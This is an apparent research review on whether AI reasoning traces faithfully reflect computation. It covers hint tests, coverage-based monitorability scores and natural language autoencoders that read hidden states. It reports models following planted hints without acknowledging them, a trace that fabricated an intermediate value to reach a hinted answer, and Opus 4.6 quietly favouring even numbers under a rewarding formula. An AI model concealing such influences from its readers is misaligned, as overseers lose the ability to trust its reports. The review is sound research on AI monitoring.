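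The losses were smaller in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with written reasoning and 69.7% with the basic prompt, and GPT-5-nano scored 60.6% and 61.9%, respectively. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gained half a point or less from reasoning. OpenAI's models also wrote much shorter traces than the open ones. GPT-5-mini averaged about 350 characters, compared with about 3,600 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that shorter traces make a model less likely to invent things, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the idea.

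The basic prompt didn't forbid reasoning and only told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant that solves the user's question. Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason on text-only problems even when told not to, so some of these direct answers probably followed some written reasoning. A comparison that strictly prevented reasoning might show larger differences in either direction.

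### Details that were never in the picture

A model could do worse on spatial questions because its trace leaves out something it saw. Kancheti and colleagues tested whether models were instead answering without using the picture, by replacing every picture with a plain grey one. Random guessing would score 38.8% across the thirteen sets. Most of the eight models trained to reason scored higher, up to 44.5% for Vision-G1, so they could sometimes guess the answer from the question and options alone. Vision-G1 was also the only one of the eight to beat the original model with the real pictures.

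They then added an option, "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time with the basic prompt but 43.4% of the time when it had to write out its thinking. The models trained to reason chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL, one of these models, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image with trees above it, and gave coordinates for both.

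The trace here described a cave, some trees and their positions, none of which came from the image. ViGoRL presumably relied on what is usual for caves and trees, as Kancheti and colleagues suggest. An invented detail is in one respect worse than a missing one, because later steps can build on it and the reader sees no gap.

The exact percentages are open to doubt. ViGoRL was prompted to pick the most relevant option when the right answer was unclear, and on one of the thirteen sets all models were prompted never to refuse. Under the paper's scoring instructions, a separate judge model also counts "cannot determine" as no answer unless the response includes the letter of an option. If the researchers used the same instructions for this test, some correct answers may have counted as wrong. The comparison within Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the most convincing, because the weights and images were the same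 and only the request to think in writing changed. But the test with grey images only shows what a model does when it has nothing to see, and doesn't measure how often the same model invents details of a real photograph.

### Looking less at the image as the trace grows

Longer traces may also weaken a model's use of the image. Several groups have measured how much of a model's attention goes to the image as it writes. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports that this attention drops markedly after roughly the first fifth of the trace, and calls the effect visual forgetting. *Remember-R1* (2026) still describes it as a key weakness of current models. The word "forgetting" is a little misleading, because the image normally stays in the model's input throughout. A falling share of attention is also weak evidence of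 harm, since the model may already have taken what it needs from the image and has more and more text to attend to.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested whether the decline matters by either inserting the image again at regular intervals or interrupting the trace with sentences such as "I have to look back". Both interventions sharply increased attention to the image and improved the models' answers. The inserted sentences contain no information about the image, so in those cases the model must already have had access to whatever information helped it. But the interruption may also have made the model check its arithmetic or logic, so the gain doesn't prove that the earlier errors came from too little attention to the image.

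Written text can also override an image. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) tested models that had already reasoned about a question and then had to answer it from an image that called for a different answer. Versions of a model trained to think at length were more likely to get this wrong than ordinary versions of the same model. Without an image, they repeated their earlier answer less often than the ordinary versions in all three pairs of models, so they did not have a stronger general preference for it. Blocking the models' access to their earlier reasoning removed a large part of the problem, which suggests that the old text was misleading them even though they could see the right evidence.

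The same thing may happen within a single trace. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) studies tasks such as telling very similar categories apart by small visual details. It argues that once a model has described a part or a texture wrongly, its later steps tend to reinforce the mistake instead of returning to the image. After reinforcement learning on these tasks, one model was almost equally accurate whether it wrote a long reasoning trace or only gave the answer.

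Some developers now try to keep visual information in the reasoning itself. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) lists several such methods. One alternates pieces of the image with written steps, another lets the model reason partly in continuous visual vectors, and a third puts the image back in at critical stages and removes the parts no longer needed. Vectors are easier to justify here than in arithmetic, where the written steps already contain the numbers. If a vector preserves the shape of a nose that no phrase describes, it adds information that a longer written trace could not.

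### Losses in newer models

Comparisons from June and October 2026 show gains on some visual tasks and losses on others. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a set of spatial questions about video, compares nine models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points on questions that require combining several frames, and eight of the nine models improved. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point on questions about what is visible at the moment, and six of the nine did worse. The overall effect depended more on the particular model than on its number of parameters. Within Qwen3.5, it ranged from a loss of 1.3 points in the 4-billion-parameter version to a gain of 6.7 points in the 9-billion-parameter version. In three other model families, 60% to 80% of the wrong reasoning traces contained mistakes about the visual evidence.

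*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar division in twelve open-weight models. Thinking raised accuracy by about 14 points on each of two tasks and lowered it by 8.9 and 7.4 points on two others. The average gain across all tasks was only 0.9 points. An average like this can hide the harm that written reasoning regularly does to one kind of answer.

There is less evidence about the flagship models of late 2026. GPT-5 lost less than a point in the tests by Kancheti and colleagues, and several newer models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a fair comparison is difficult. The large losses on faces, grammars and licence plates all come from models released in 2024. Newer models may well avoid some of these errors, since they only need to use the text more carefully to check the length of a string or look up an earlier plate. That care would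 help less with visual details that the model can't name.

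## Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

A trace can also leave out something that clearly affected the answer. To test for this, researchers plant the influence themselves, so they know what the trace should mention. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, start with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. A model reasons in writing and correctly chooses the Mississippian culture. The researchers then ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the Hohokam culture. If the model switches to B, a second model (the judge) reads the new trace and decides whether it makes clear that the professor's opinion changed the answer, rather than just mentioning the professor.

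Chua and Evans estimate that models switch answers for reasons unrelated to a cue on 1% to 5% of questions. When they added a cue, reasoning models switched about 10% to 30% of the time. A few of those switches therefore probably had nothing to do with the cue, and in those cases a trace that doesn't mention the cue leaves nothing out.

When a model follows a bad hint without mentioning it, the wrong answer comes from following the hint, not from the omission, because the hint is still available to the model in the prompt. Only the person reading the trace may be missing information.

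### Rates of acknowledgement since 2023

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They arranged the options so that the right answer always had the same letter, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

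*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, tested in the same year whether a model uses its trace at all. They cut traces short, reworded them, replaced them with dots or inserted mistakes. On algebra problems, the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the traces hardly affected accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in the choice of words. A trace can do well on these tests and still fail a hint test, because a model can depend heavily on a trace that never mentions the hint.

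Chua and Evans found that models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints much more often than other models. The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the trace acknowledged the cue:

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square next to one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
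| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer presented as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, acknowledged the professor 7% of the time. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged it close to 0% of the time.

Chua and Evans suggest that training explains the difference. DeepSeek mainly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, whereas developers usually trained older models with a reward model that scored the whole response. To test which responses such a reward model might score higher, the researchers had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response that didn't acknowledge the cue higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o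 was a substitute for reward models that the researchers couldn't use.

Another 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reported lower rates of acknowledgment. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 40% to 90%, with little relation to model size. R1's rate was 75%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the developer may have updated the model.

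The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the judge. The models Young tested switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of those traces, while a keyword search backed up by three other judge models found one in 82.6%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search accepted phrases such as "the professor believes", so much of this gap probably comes from traces that mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer.

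Most of these acknowledgements never reach the user. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but the gap isn't good evidence of this because a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

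### A correct fact that goes unmentioned

In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie tested hints that give the correct answer, unlike the hints in Young's tests, which point to wrong ones. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 450 questions on school science, arithmetic and general facts. They then asked again, including the correct answer as a guess from the user, which they call the key fact. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model and question set.

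For each of the six models, one of the researchers read 30 traces in which the answer had changed from wrong to right. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of these traces didn't acknowledge the guess. Of those, 37% to 59% were still logically valid, meaning that the written steps were consistent and sufficient to reach the answer. Across all six models, 173 traces left out the guess, and 87 of those were valid.

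In the crates problem, a user might suggest 132, and the model might write "12 + 6 + 15 = 33, and 33 × 4 = 132" without mentioning the suggestion. These steps are enough for a bookkeeper to check the bill, but not for someone to decide whether to trust the model with the next delivery, because the model may have needed the suggestion to get the sum right.

Richards and colleagues conclude that valid traces like these did not produce the answers. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never altered a trace to see whether the answer changed. The guess may have steered the model towards a correct calculation, which then produced the answer. Some of the changes may also have had little to do with what the guess said. Without a guess, Mistral 8B scored 17% on yes/no questions, far below the 50% expected by chance, so many of its responses probably had no readable answer. Adding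 a guess may have fixed the format of the responses as well as supplying the fact.

Models may be especially unlikely to acknowledge helpful hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava regard many of these traces as incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any written account has to be selective. They first reproduced the usual result of hint tests with three small models, on two sets of science questions and one set of yes/no questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in a tag that looked like the question's metadata, or a black square next to an option. For every combination of model, question set and hint, about 80% or more of the traces behind switched answers did not acknowledge the hint. With the metadata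 and the squares, the share was nearly 100%.

Some of these traces contained no reasoning. After receiving a hint, Llama 3 8B often wrote nothing or only repeated the token that marks the end of a text. On the science set ARC-Easy, this was true of 1,014 of the 1,123 traces that failed to acknowledge the metadata. These traces are certainly incomplete, but they are weak evidence of how a model chooses what to write.

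The black squares changed only 3% to 4% of answers on ARC-Easy, which is within the range that Chua and Evans attribute to unrelated causes. Many of the traces may therefore omit a hint that had no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the traces that didn't mention the hint. A trace passes their filler test if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. In the other test, FUR, they train the model to make one written step less likely, then check whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. If the answer changes for any step, the trace counts as faithful. FUR can be used only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning.

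These are the results for the professor's opinion on ARC-Easy, in percent. The last two columns cover only traces that failed to acknowledge the hint and that the test could use:

| Model | No acknowledgement | Faithful by the filler test | Faithful by FUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 | 45 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 39 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92 | 56 | 89 |

Many of the traces therefore contributed to the answer, even though they would count as unfaithful on the hint test. This doesn't show that the hint test is wrong, because a trace can influence the answer and still leave out the hint. The rates varied widely, and on the yes/no questions, none of Gemma's traces passed the filler test when the hint was the professor's opinion or the metadata.

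FUR's standard is also lenient, since a trace passes if even one step succeeds. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the extra training changed answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 7.5% for Gemma in the table. If a trace had five steps and each had a 7.5% chance of changing the answer by accident, 32% of traces would pass, close to the 34% they found. For Llama 3.2 3B the rate was 2.4%, so only about 11% of such traces would pass by accident. The 65% that did pass is therefore much stronger evidence.

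### Sixteen samples instead of one

If a model leaves out the hint because it is being selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, it should mention the hint in some other trace for the same question. If the trace is truly unfaithful, more attempts shouldn't help. They drew 128 samples per question and kept the n samples that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples does so is

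faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor's opinion, Gemma reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and the black squares, the figures hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is due to tight limits on length.

However, repeated sampling makes any occasional behaviour look common. If a model has a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint in each sample, 16 independent samples will include at least one acknowledgement 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81% of the time. Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% to 20% of its single answers. At 17%, we would expect about 95% after 16 samples, so repeated sampling is enough to explain the result of nearly 90%. A model that deliberately concealed the hint nine times out of ten would produce the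 same kind of curve as one that left it out to save space.

More samples also don't give the model more space, because each trace is as long as before. Other studies suggest that a lack of space is rarely the problem. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, an early version of Chua and Evans's study, some of the models without reasoning training wrote 10 to 15 sentences on average, and acknowledging the hint would have taken only one more. Telling the models without reasoning training to include all relevant factors made no significant difference. Young's models also showed no consistent link between trace length and acknowledgement. GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace of 951 tokens and acknowledged 85% of hints, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote four times as much and acknowledged 57%.

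Zaman and Srivastava see the difference between kinds of hint as a sign that faithful@k works, because a measure that rose for every kind of hint would be uninformative. But by that reasoning, the flat results for the metadata and the squares suggest real unfaithfulness, at least where the hint caused the switch.

Errors by the judge may account for part of Gemma's rise. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with human readers on 100 traces. The judge found only 31% of the acknowledgements that people found, and it reported an acknowledgement in 11% of the traces where people found none. These errors nearly cancel out when only one sample is taken, since people counted about 16 acknowledgements in the 100 traces and the judge about 14. But over 16 samples, an 11% rate of false reports would by itself bring faithful@16 to about 85%. The flat results show that the rate can't have been the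 same for every kind of hint, but it may have been higher when traces mentioned a professor.

### How an unmentioned hint affects the trace

A hint can affect an answer directly, when the model reads it while answering, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes beforehand. Zaman and Srivastava separated these effects with causal mediation analysis. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint, and c_h a trace written with the hint that doesn't mention it. If p_h is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

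NDE = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

NIE = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

where E is the average over questions. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old trace, and the indirect effect swaps in the new trace but leaves out the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 5% with neither, 25% with only the hint and 35% with only the new trace. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 30.

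The indirect effect of the professor's opinion was above zero for every model and set of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for the metadata, which simply gives an answer, but usually smaller for the black squares. The new traces also made the other options less likely, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model less likely to write reasoning that supported its original answer.

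An indirect effect can't rule out that the traces are purely rationalisations written after the model has settled on an answer, though Zaman and Srivastava conclude that they are not. If a model first decides on B because of the professor and then writes a convincing argument for B, reading that argument makes B a more likely choice. Some traces also state the answer, which a model can copy.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied where in the trace the hint takes effect. They used 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model noticeably more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model continue from each cut 100 times, using a prompt without the hint.

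The longer the opening of a trace the researchers kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, because the hint seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The gradual rise is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers chose only traces that ended in the hinted answer. The opening of a trace that ends in a given answer probably makes that answer more likely, even without a hint. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, and this finding doesn't have the same problem because it comes from the full set of traces.

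If hints work through many small nudges, there may be no single step in which the model uses the hint and fails to write it down. That would support Zaman and Srivastava's view that the written steps can be real reasoning. It would also make the hint's influence harder to detect, because every sentence may look reasonable.

### When an omission defeats the purpose

Barez and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation has to identify all the causally important factors. They don't expect a trace to describe every internal operation, so they accept some of the compression that Zaman and Srivastava consider unavoidable. But a hint that changes the answer is causally important, so by their standard a faithful trace has to mention it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness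 is still dangerous.

They are concerned with how people use traces. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on traces to reflect the model's actual computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. A doctor who reads a sensible argument for a diagnosis needs to know if the model was really following a guess in the referral letter. It makes no difference to the doctor whether the model left this out to be brief or for some other reason. If the model acknowledged the guess in one of 15 other samples, that would help only if someone generated and read them.

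Some traces contain false steps as well as omissions. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended in 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The trace presented this made-up value as the result of a calculation.

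The pattern of omissions also makes simple compression a less likely explanation. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a hint based on unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a reminder of their supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Both hints take one sentence to mention. Chua and Evans suspect that training makes some influences seem more acceptable to mention than others. If so, readers are more likely to miss certain kinds of influence, and a longer trace may not help.

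Planted hints can't show how often traces omit something that changed the answer in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a method that finds unfaithful traces without planting a known cue. It also finds traces that contain nothing false but leave out important parts of the decision, so a reader couldn't predict what the model would do. These are individual examples, and there is no systematic count yet.

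### Traces that contain enough to reach the answer

Two measures from October 2025 don't depend on hints. Meek and colleagues proposed one, verbosity, which measures how fully a trace lists the factors needed to solve the task. They combined it with faithfulness to score how easily someone could monitor a model. According to Young's summary, they found that models can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors, and that model families differ sharply in how easy they are to monitor.

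Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called coverage in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A judge model gives each trace 0 to 4 points according to whether a person could follow it to the answer without adding any significant reasoning. If the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, a trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2 points, because it doesn't show where 25 came from. A full derivation gets 4, even if the model then adds a mistaken correction, as long as its final answer is still 5.

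They applied the measure to five reasoning models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the traces that lost points, Qwen3 sometimes guessed a crucial step without marking it as a guess, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculation. A different judge model gave similar scores.

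These high scores are compatible with the low rates of acknowledgement in hint tests. A trace that shows a correct calculation of 132 but doesn't mention the user's guess would get the top coverage score, because the guess isn't needed to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues also chose questions that they expected models to need written reasoning for, whereas following a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model therefore has much less need to write about a professor's opinion than to write down an intermediate result.

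Coverage tests more directly than a hint test whether traces leave out details the model needs, but Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to correct answers. They did this to keep a model's lack of ability from affecting the measure, which also excludes any trace in which a missing detail caused a wrong answer. Even among correct answers, a capable judge model may fill in a missing step and score the trace as if the step were there. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's abilities determine which steps it looks for.

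## Putting hidden computation into words

Hint tests and coverage scores both start from text that a model wrote while working out an answer. Researchers can also start from a computation done without writing anything and test whether a model can describe it afterwards. Some have asked the model that did the computation, and others have trained a second model to describe it from the first model's hidden states. If neither model can describe a computation, we should expect ordinary reasoning traces to have gaps too.

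### Explaining a skill learned without steps

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to solve four kinds of task without writing any steps, then asked the models to explain what they were doing.

The most informative task uses two tables. The first gives a whole number for each of several Greek letters, and the second gives a colour for each number. The model sees a pair of letters and has to name a colour. Suppose alpha is 14, delta is 9 and the colour for 5 is green. The model has to look up 14 and 9, subtract the smaller from the larger to get 5, and look up the colour for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from the training examples. Both tables change at random every time, so it can't memorise the colours. A model that keeps getting the colour right has almost certainly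 computed the difference in its hidden states, and the researchers know the three values it should have used (14, 9 and 5). In chess, by contrast, a model might have a good reason for a move that nobody else would recognise.

The other tasks were sorting short lists of numbers in increasing order, finding the first move in chess puzzles, and playing Hot Square Capture, a game the researchers invented. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square at a time. A piece can capture the other only when it moves from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to justify it. In a separate conversation, they asked for the rules of every task except chess. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the real rules and graded the explanations.

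Accuracy rose on all four tasks. On chess and Hot Square Capture, the explanations did not improve, and the models invented rules, such as one about the square between the two pieces being hot. Sorting is the only task on which Ryd and colleagues report that the models could explain themselves, and even there they sometimes claimed to have sorted alphabetically. Their correct explanations may also have been guesses, since increasing order is the obvious way to sort numbers. In an easier version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction, a model often stated the rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before training.

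The models failed to explain the table task, even though the rule takes only seven words to state: "Subtract the smaller number from the larger." A lack of room or vocabulary therefore can't account for the failure.

Ryd and colleagues expected models to give better explanations if they had practised in writing. They trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time with reinforcement learning, and let them reason freely in words before each move. Both learned to solve the game, so their computation evidently included the rules, but what they wrote about the rules was incoherent or illegible. Neither could state the rules or give a correct reason for a move. When asked, Llama began to make up rules, while GPT-OSS-20B kept saying it didn't know the game. The training rewarded good moves, so it didn't encourage a model to write down the rules if it could find those moves without doing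 so.

These results may not generalise far, for several reasons. The models learned each skill very narrowly. After learning to sort lists, for example, they did notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list, and such a narrow skill may be harder to describe. Training also damaged their ability to explain anything. After long training on chess, they tended to answer questions about chess with only moves, so Ryd and colleagues can't tell whether a model is unable to explain a particular move or can no longer discuss chess at all. Both models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently. One reader suspected that models trained to reason would do much better, but Ryd replied that GPT-OSS-20B is such a model. Ryd and colleagues also mention earlier research in which models that had learned to estimate house prices could report how much weight they gave to different factors.

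Asking about the rules in a separate conversation is also a limited test, because the model has no hidden states from the task to read. It can answer only if training stored the rule in a form it can state. A model writing a trace does have the relevant hidden states as it writes. Asking the model to justify a move is closer to writing a trace, since the move is still in the conversation, but the models also did badly on this in both games.

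### Describing a hidden state so that another model can rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, don't ask the model to explain itself. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the describer, receives a single hidden state h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. It never sees the text that produced h. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce h again. The researchers train the pair to minimise the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one:

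L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, and when the researchers started with unmodified copies, the describer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each hidden state. The prompt asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the describer learned how to talk about hidden states from another model's guesses about them. A penalty for moving too far from this starting style then helped keep the descriptions readable.

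The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be with the average alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. For Gemma 3 27B, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

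A description can have a nearly perfect FVE and still leave out information the model needs for its answer. Suppose a hidden state consisted of only two numbers. The first is 10 if the text is about a delivery and −10 if it is about the weather. The second is 1 if the text mentions damage and −1 if it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, the average state is (0, 0), and every state is at a squared distance of 10² + 1² = 101 from it. A description that gives only the topic lets the reconstructor return (10, 0) or (−10, 0), with a squared error of 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/101, or 0.99. A description that gives only the damage has an FVE of 1 − 100/101, or 0.01. Yet calculating the bill for the crates requires the information about damage, which the description with the higher FVE omits.

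Comparing FVE between models is also an unreliable way to judge how informative their descriptions are. Of the three Claude models in the study, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of informativeness.

### Results the model used but did not write down

Some descriptions of a model's hidden states reveal steps missing from its text. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple calculation whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with a separate method, which traces the influence of internal features, and found features for a number ending in 91 while the model was still reading the question.

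In another test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into hidden states, and added the difference between them to the model's hidden state. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector. The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and it didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

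When a description correctly names something the model left out of its written reasoning, the limits of language can't explain the omission.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence that descriptions depend on what is in the hidden state. They added and subtracted the states of single words to test about 30,000 analogies. For example, if we take the state for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the description of the result should mention "queen". Across four open models, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected word, and hardly any contained the subtracted one. The researchers also took models trained to conceal a word and described the difference between each model's hidden states and those of the original model. For most of the models, at least some of these descriptions contained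 the concealed word, although the prompts never mentioned it. "Book" was an exception, because it appeared in the descriptions for every model, including those trained to conceal other words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions also made false claims about the source text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics. In one case, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Descriptions are therefore less reliable about the specifics, which answers tend to depend on.

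Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to fix this by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing so throughout training mainly made the descriptions vaguer. For example, one source text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary description placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. With the extra training, the description mentioned an academic event to do with Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is correct but names no particular place. A short period of the same training at the very end worked better, making the claims more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

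### When only the price of the soup changes

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether descriptions of a model's hidden states keep the numbers in an arithmetic problem. They used the describers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. One problem asks how many cans of soup John can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each. The researchers changed only the price, so that the number of cans he could buy varied. They then tried to rebuild the model's last hidden state before the answer from its description, and compared the result with the average state over all versions of the problem. The average was closer to the real state for all three models, so within this one problem the FVE was in effect below zero.

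This doesn't prove that the descriptions left out the price, because a reconstruction can change with a small difference and still be further off for other reasons. Gemma's reconstructions clearly changed with the price, Llama's did so weakly, and Qwen's hardly at all. But a good FVE across a wide range of texts evidently doesn't guarantee that the descriptions keep a number that decides the answer.

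(Qwen's descriptions also lost to the average across different problems. Much of that error was the same every time, however, and a correction posted in the discussion of Hu and Greenblatt's article brought the error on more than three quarters of the easiest problems below the baseline.)

Hu and Greenblatt also gave the models about 900 competition problems for school students and read descriptions of the last hidden state before each answer. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen in their hidden states. The table shows Gemma's results on the 123 easiest problems, as percentages of its 45 correct and 78 wrong answers. Llama's results were similar.

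| Content of the description | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84 | 47 |
| Singles out that answer | 42 | 0 |
| At least hints at how the model got there | 76 | 14 |
| Resembles a coherent chain of thought | 16 | 1 |

For 24% of Gemma's wrong answers, the description mentioned the correct answer. This is weak evidence of a hidden solution, because the descriptions often listed several numbers and rarely singled out the correct one when the model was wrong. The figures in the last row may be low because Gemma did little coherent reasoning on these problems, or because it had not settled on an answer by the layer the describer reads, about two thirds of the way up. They therefore don't show that words failed to capture its reasoning.

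The describer could also be guessing the problem and making up plausible steps. To test how well this would work, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten imitations led to a reconstruction as good as the one from the real description.

One mistake seemed to have a clear explanation. Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed that mention and changed the hidden state accordingly, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 problems with a possible mistake to edit, this method corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the hidden state was often enough to correct an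 answer, as with random vectors in the patching experiments.

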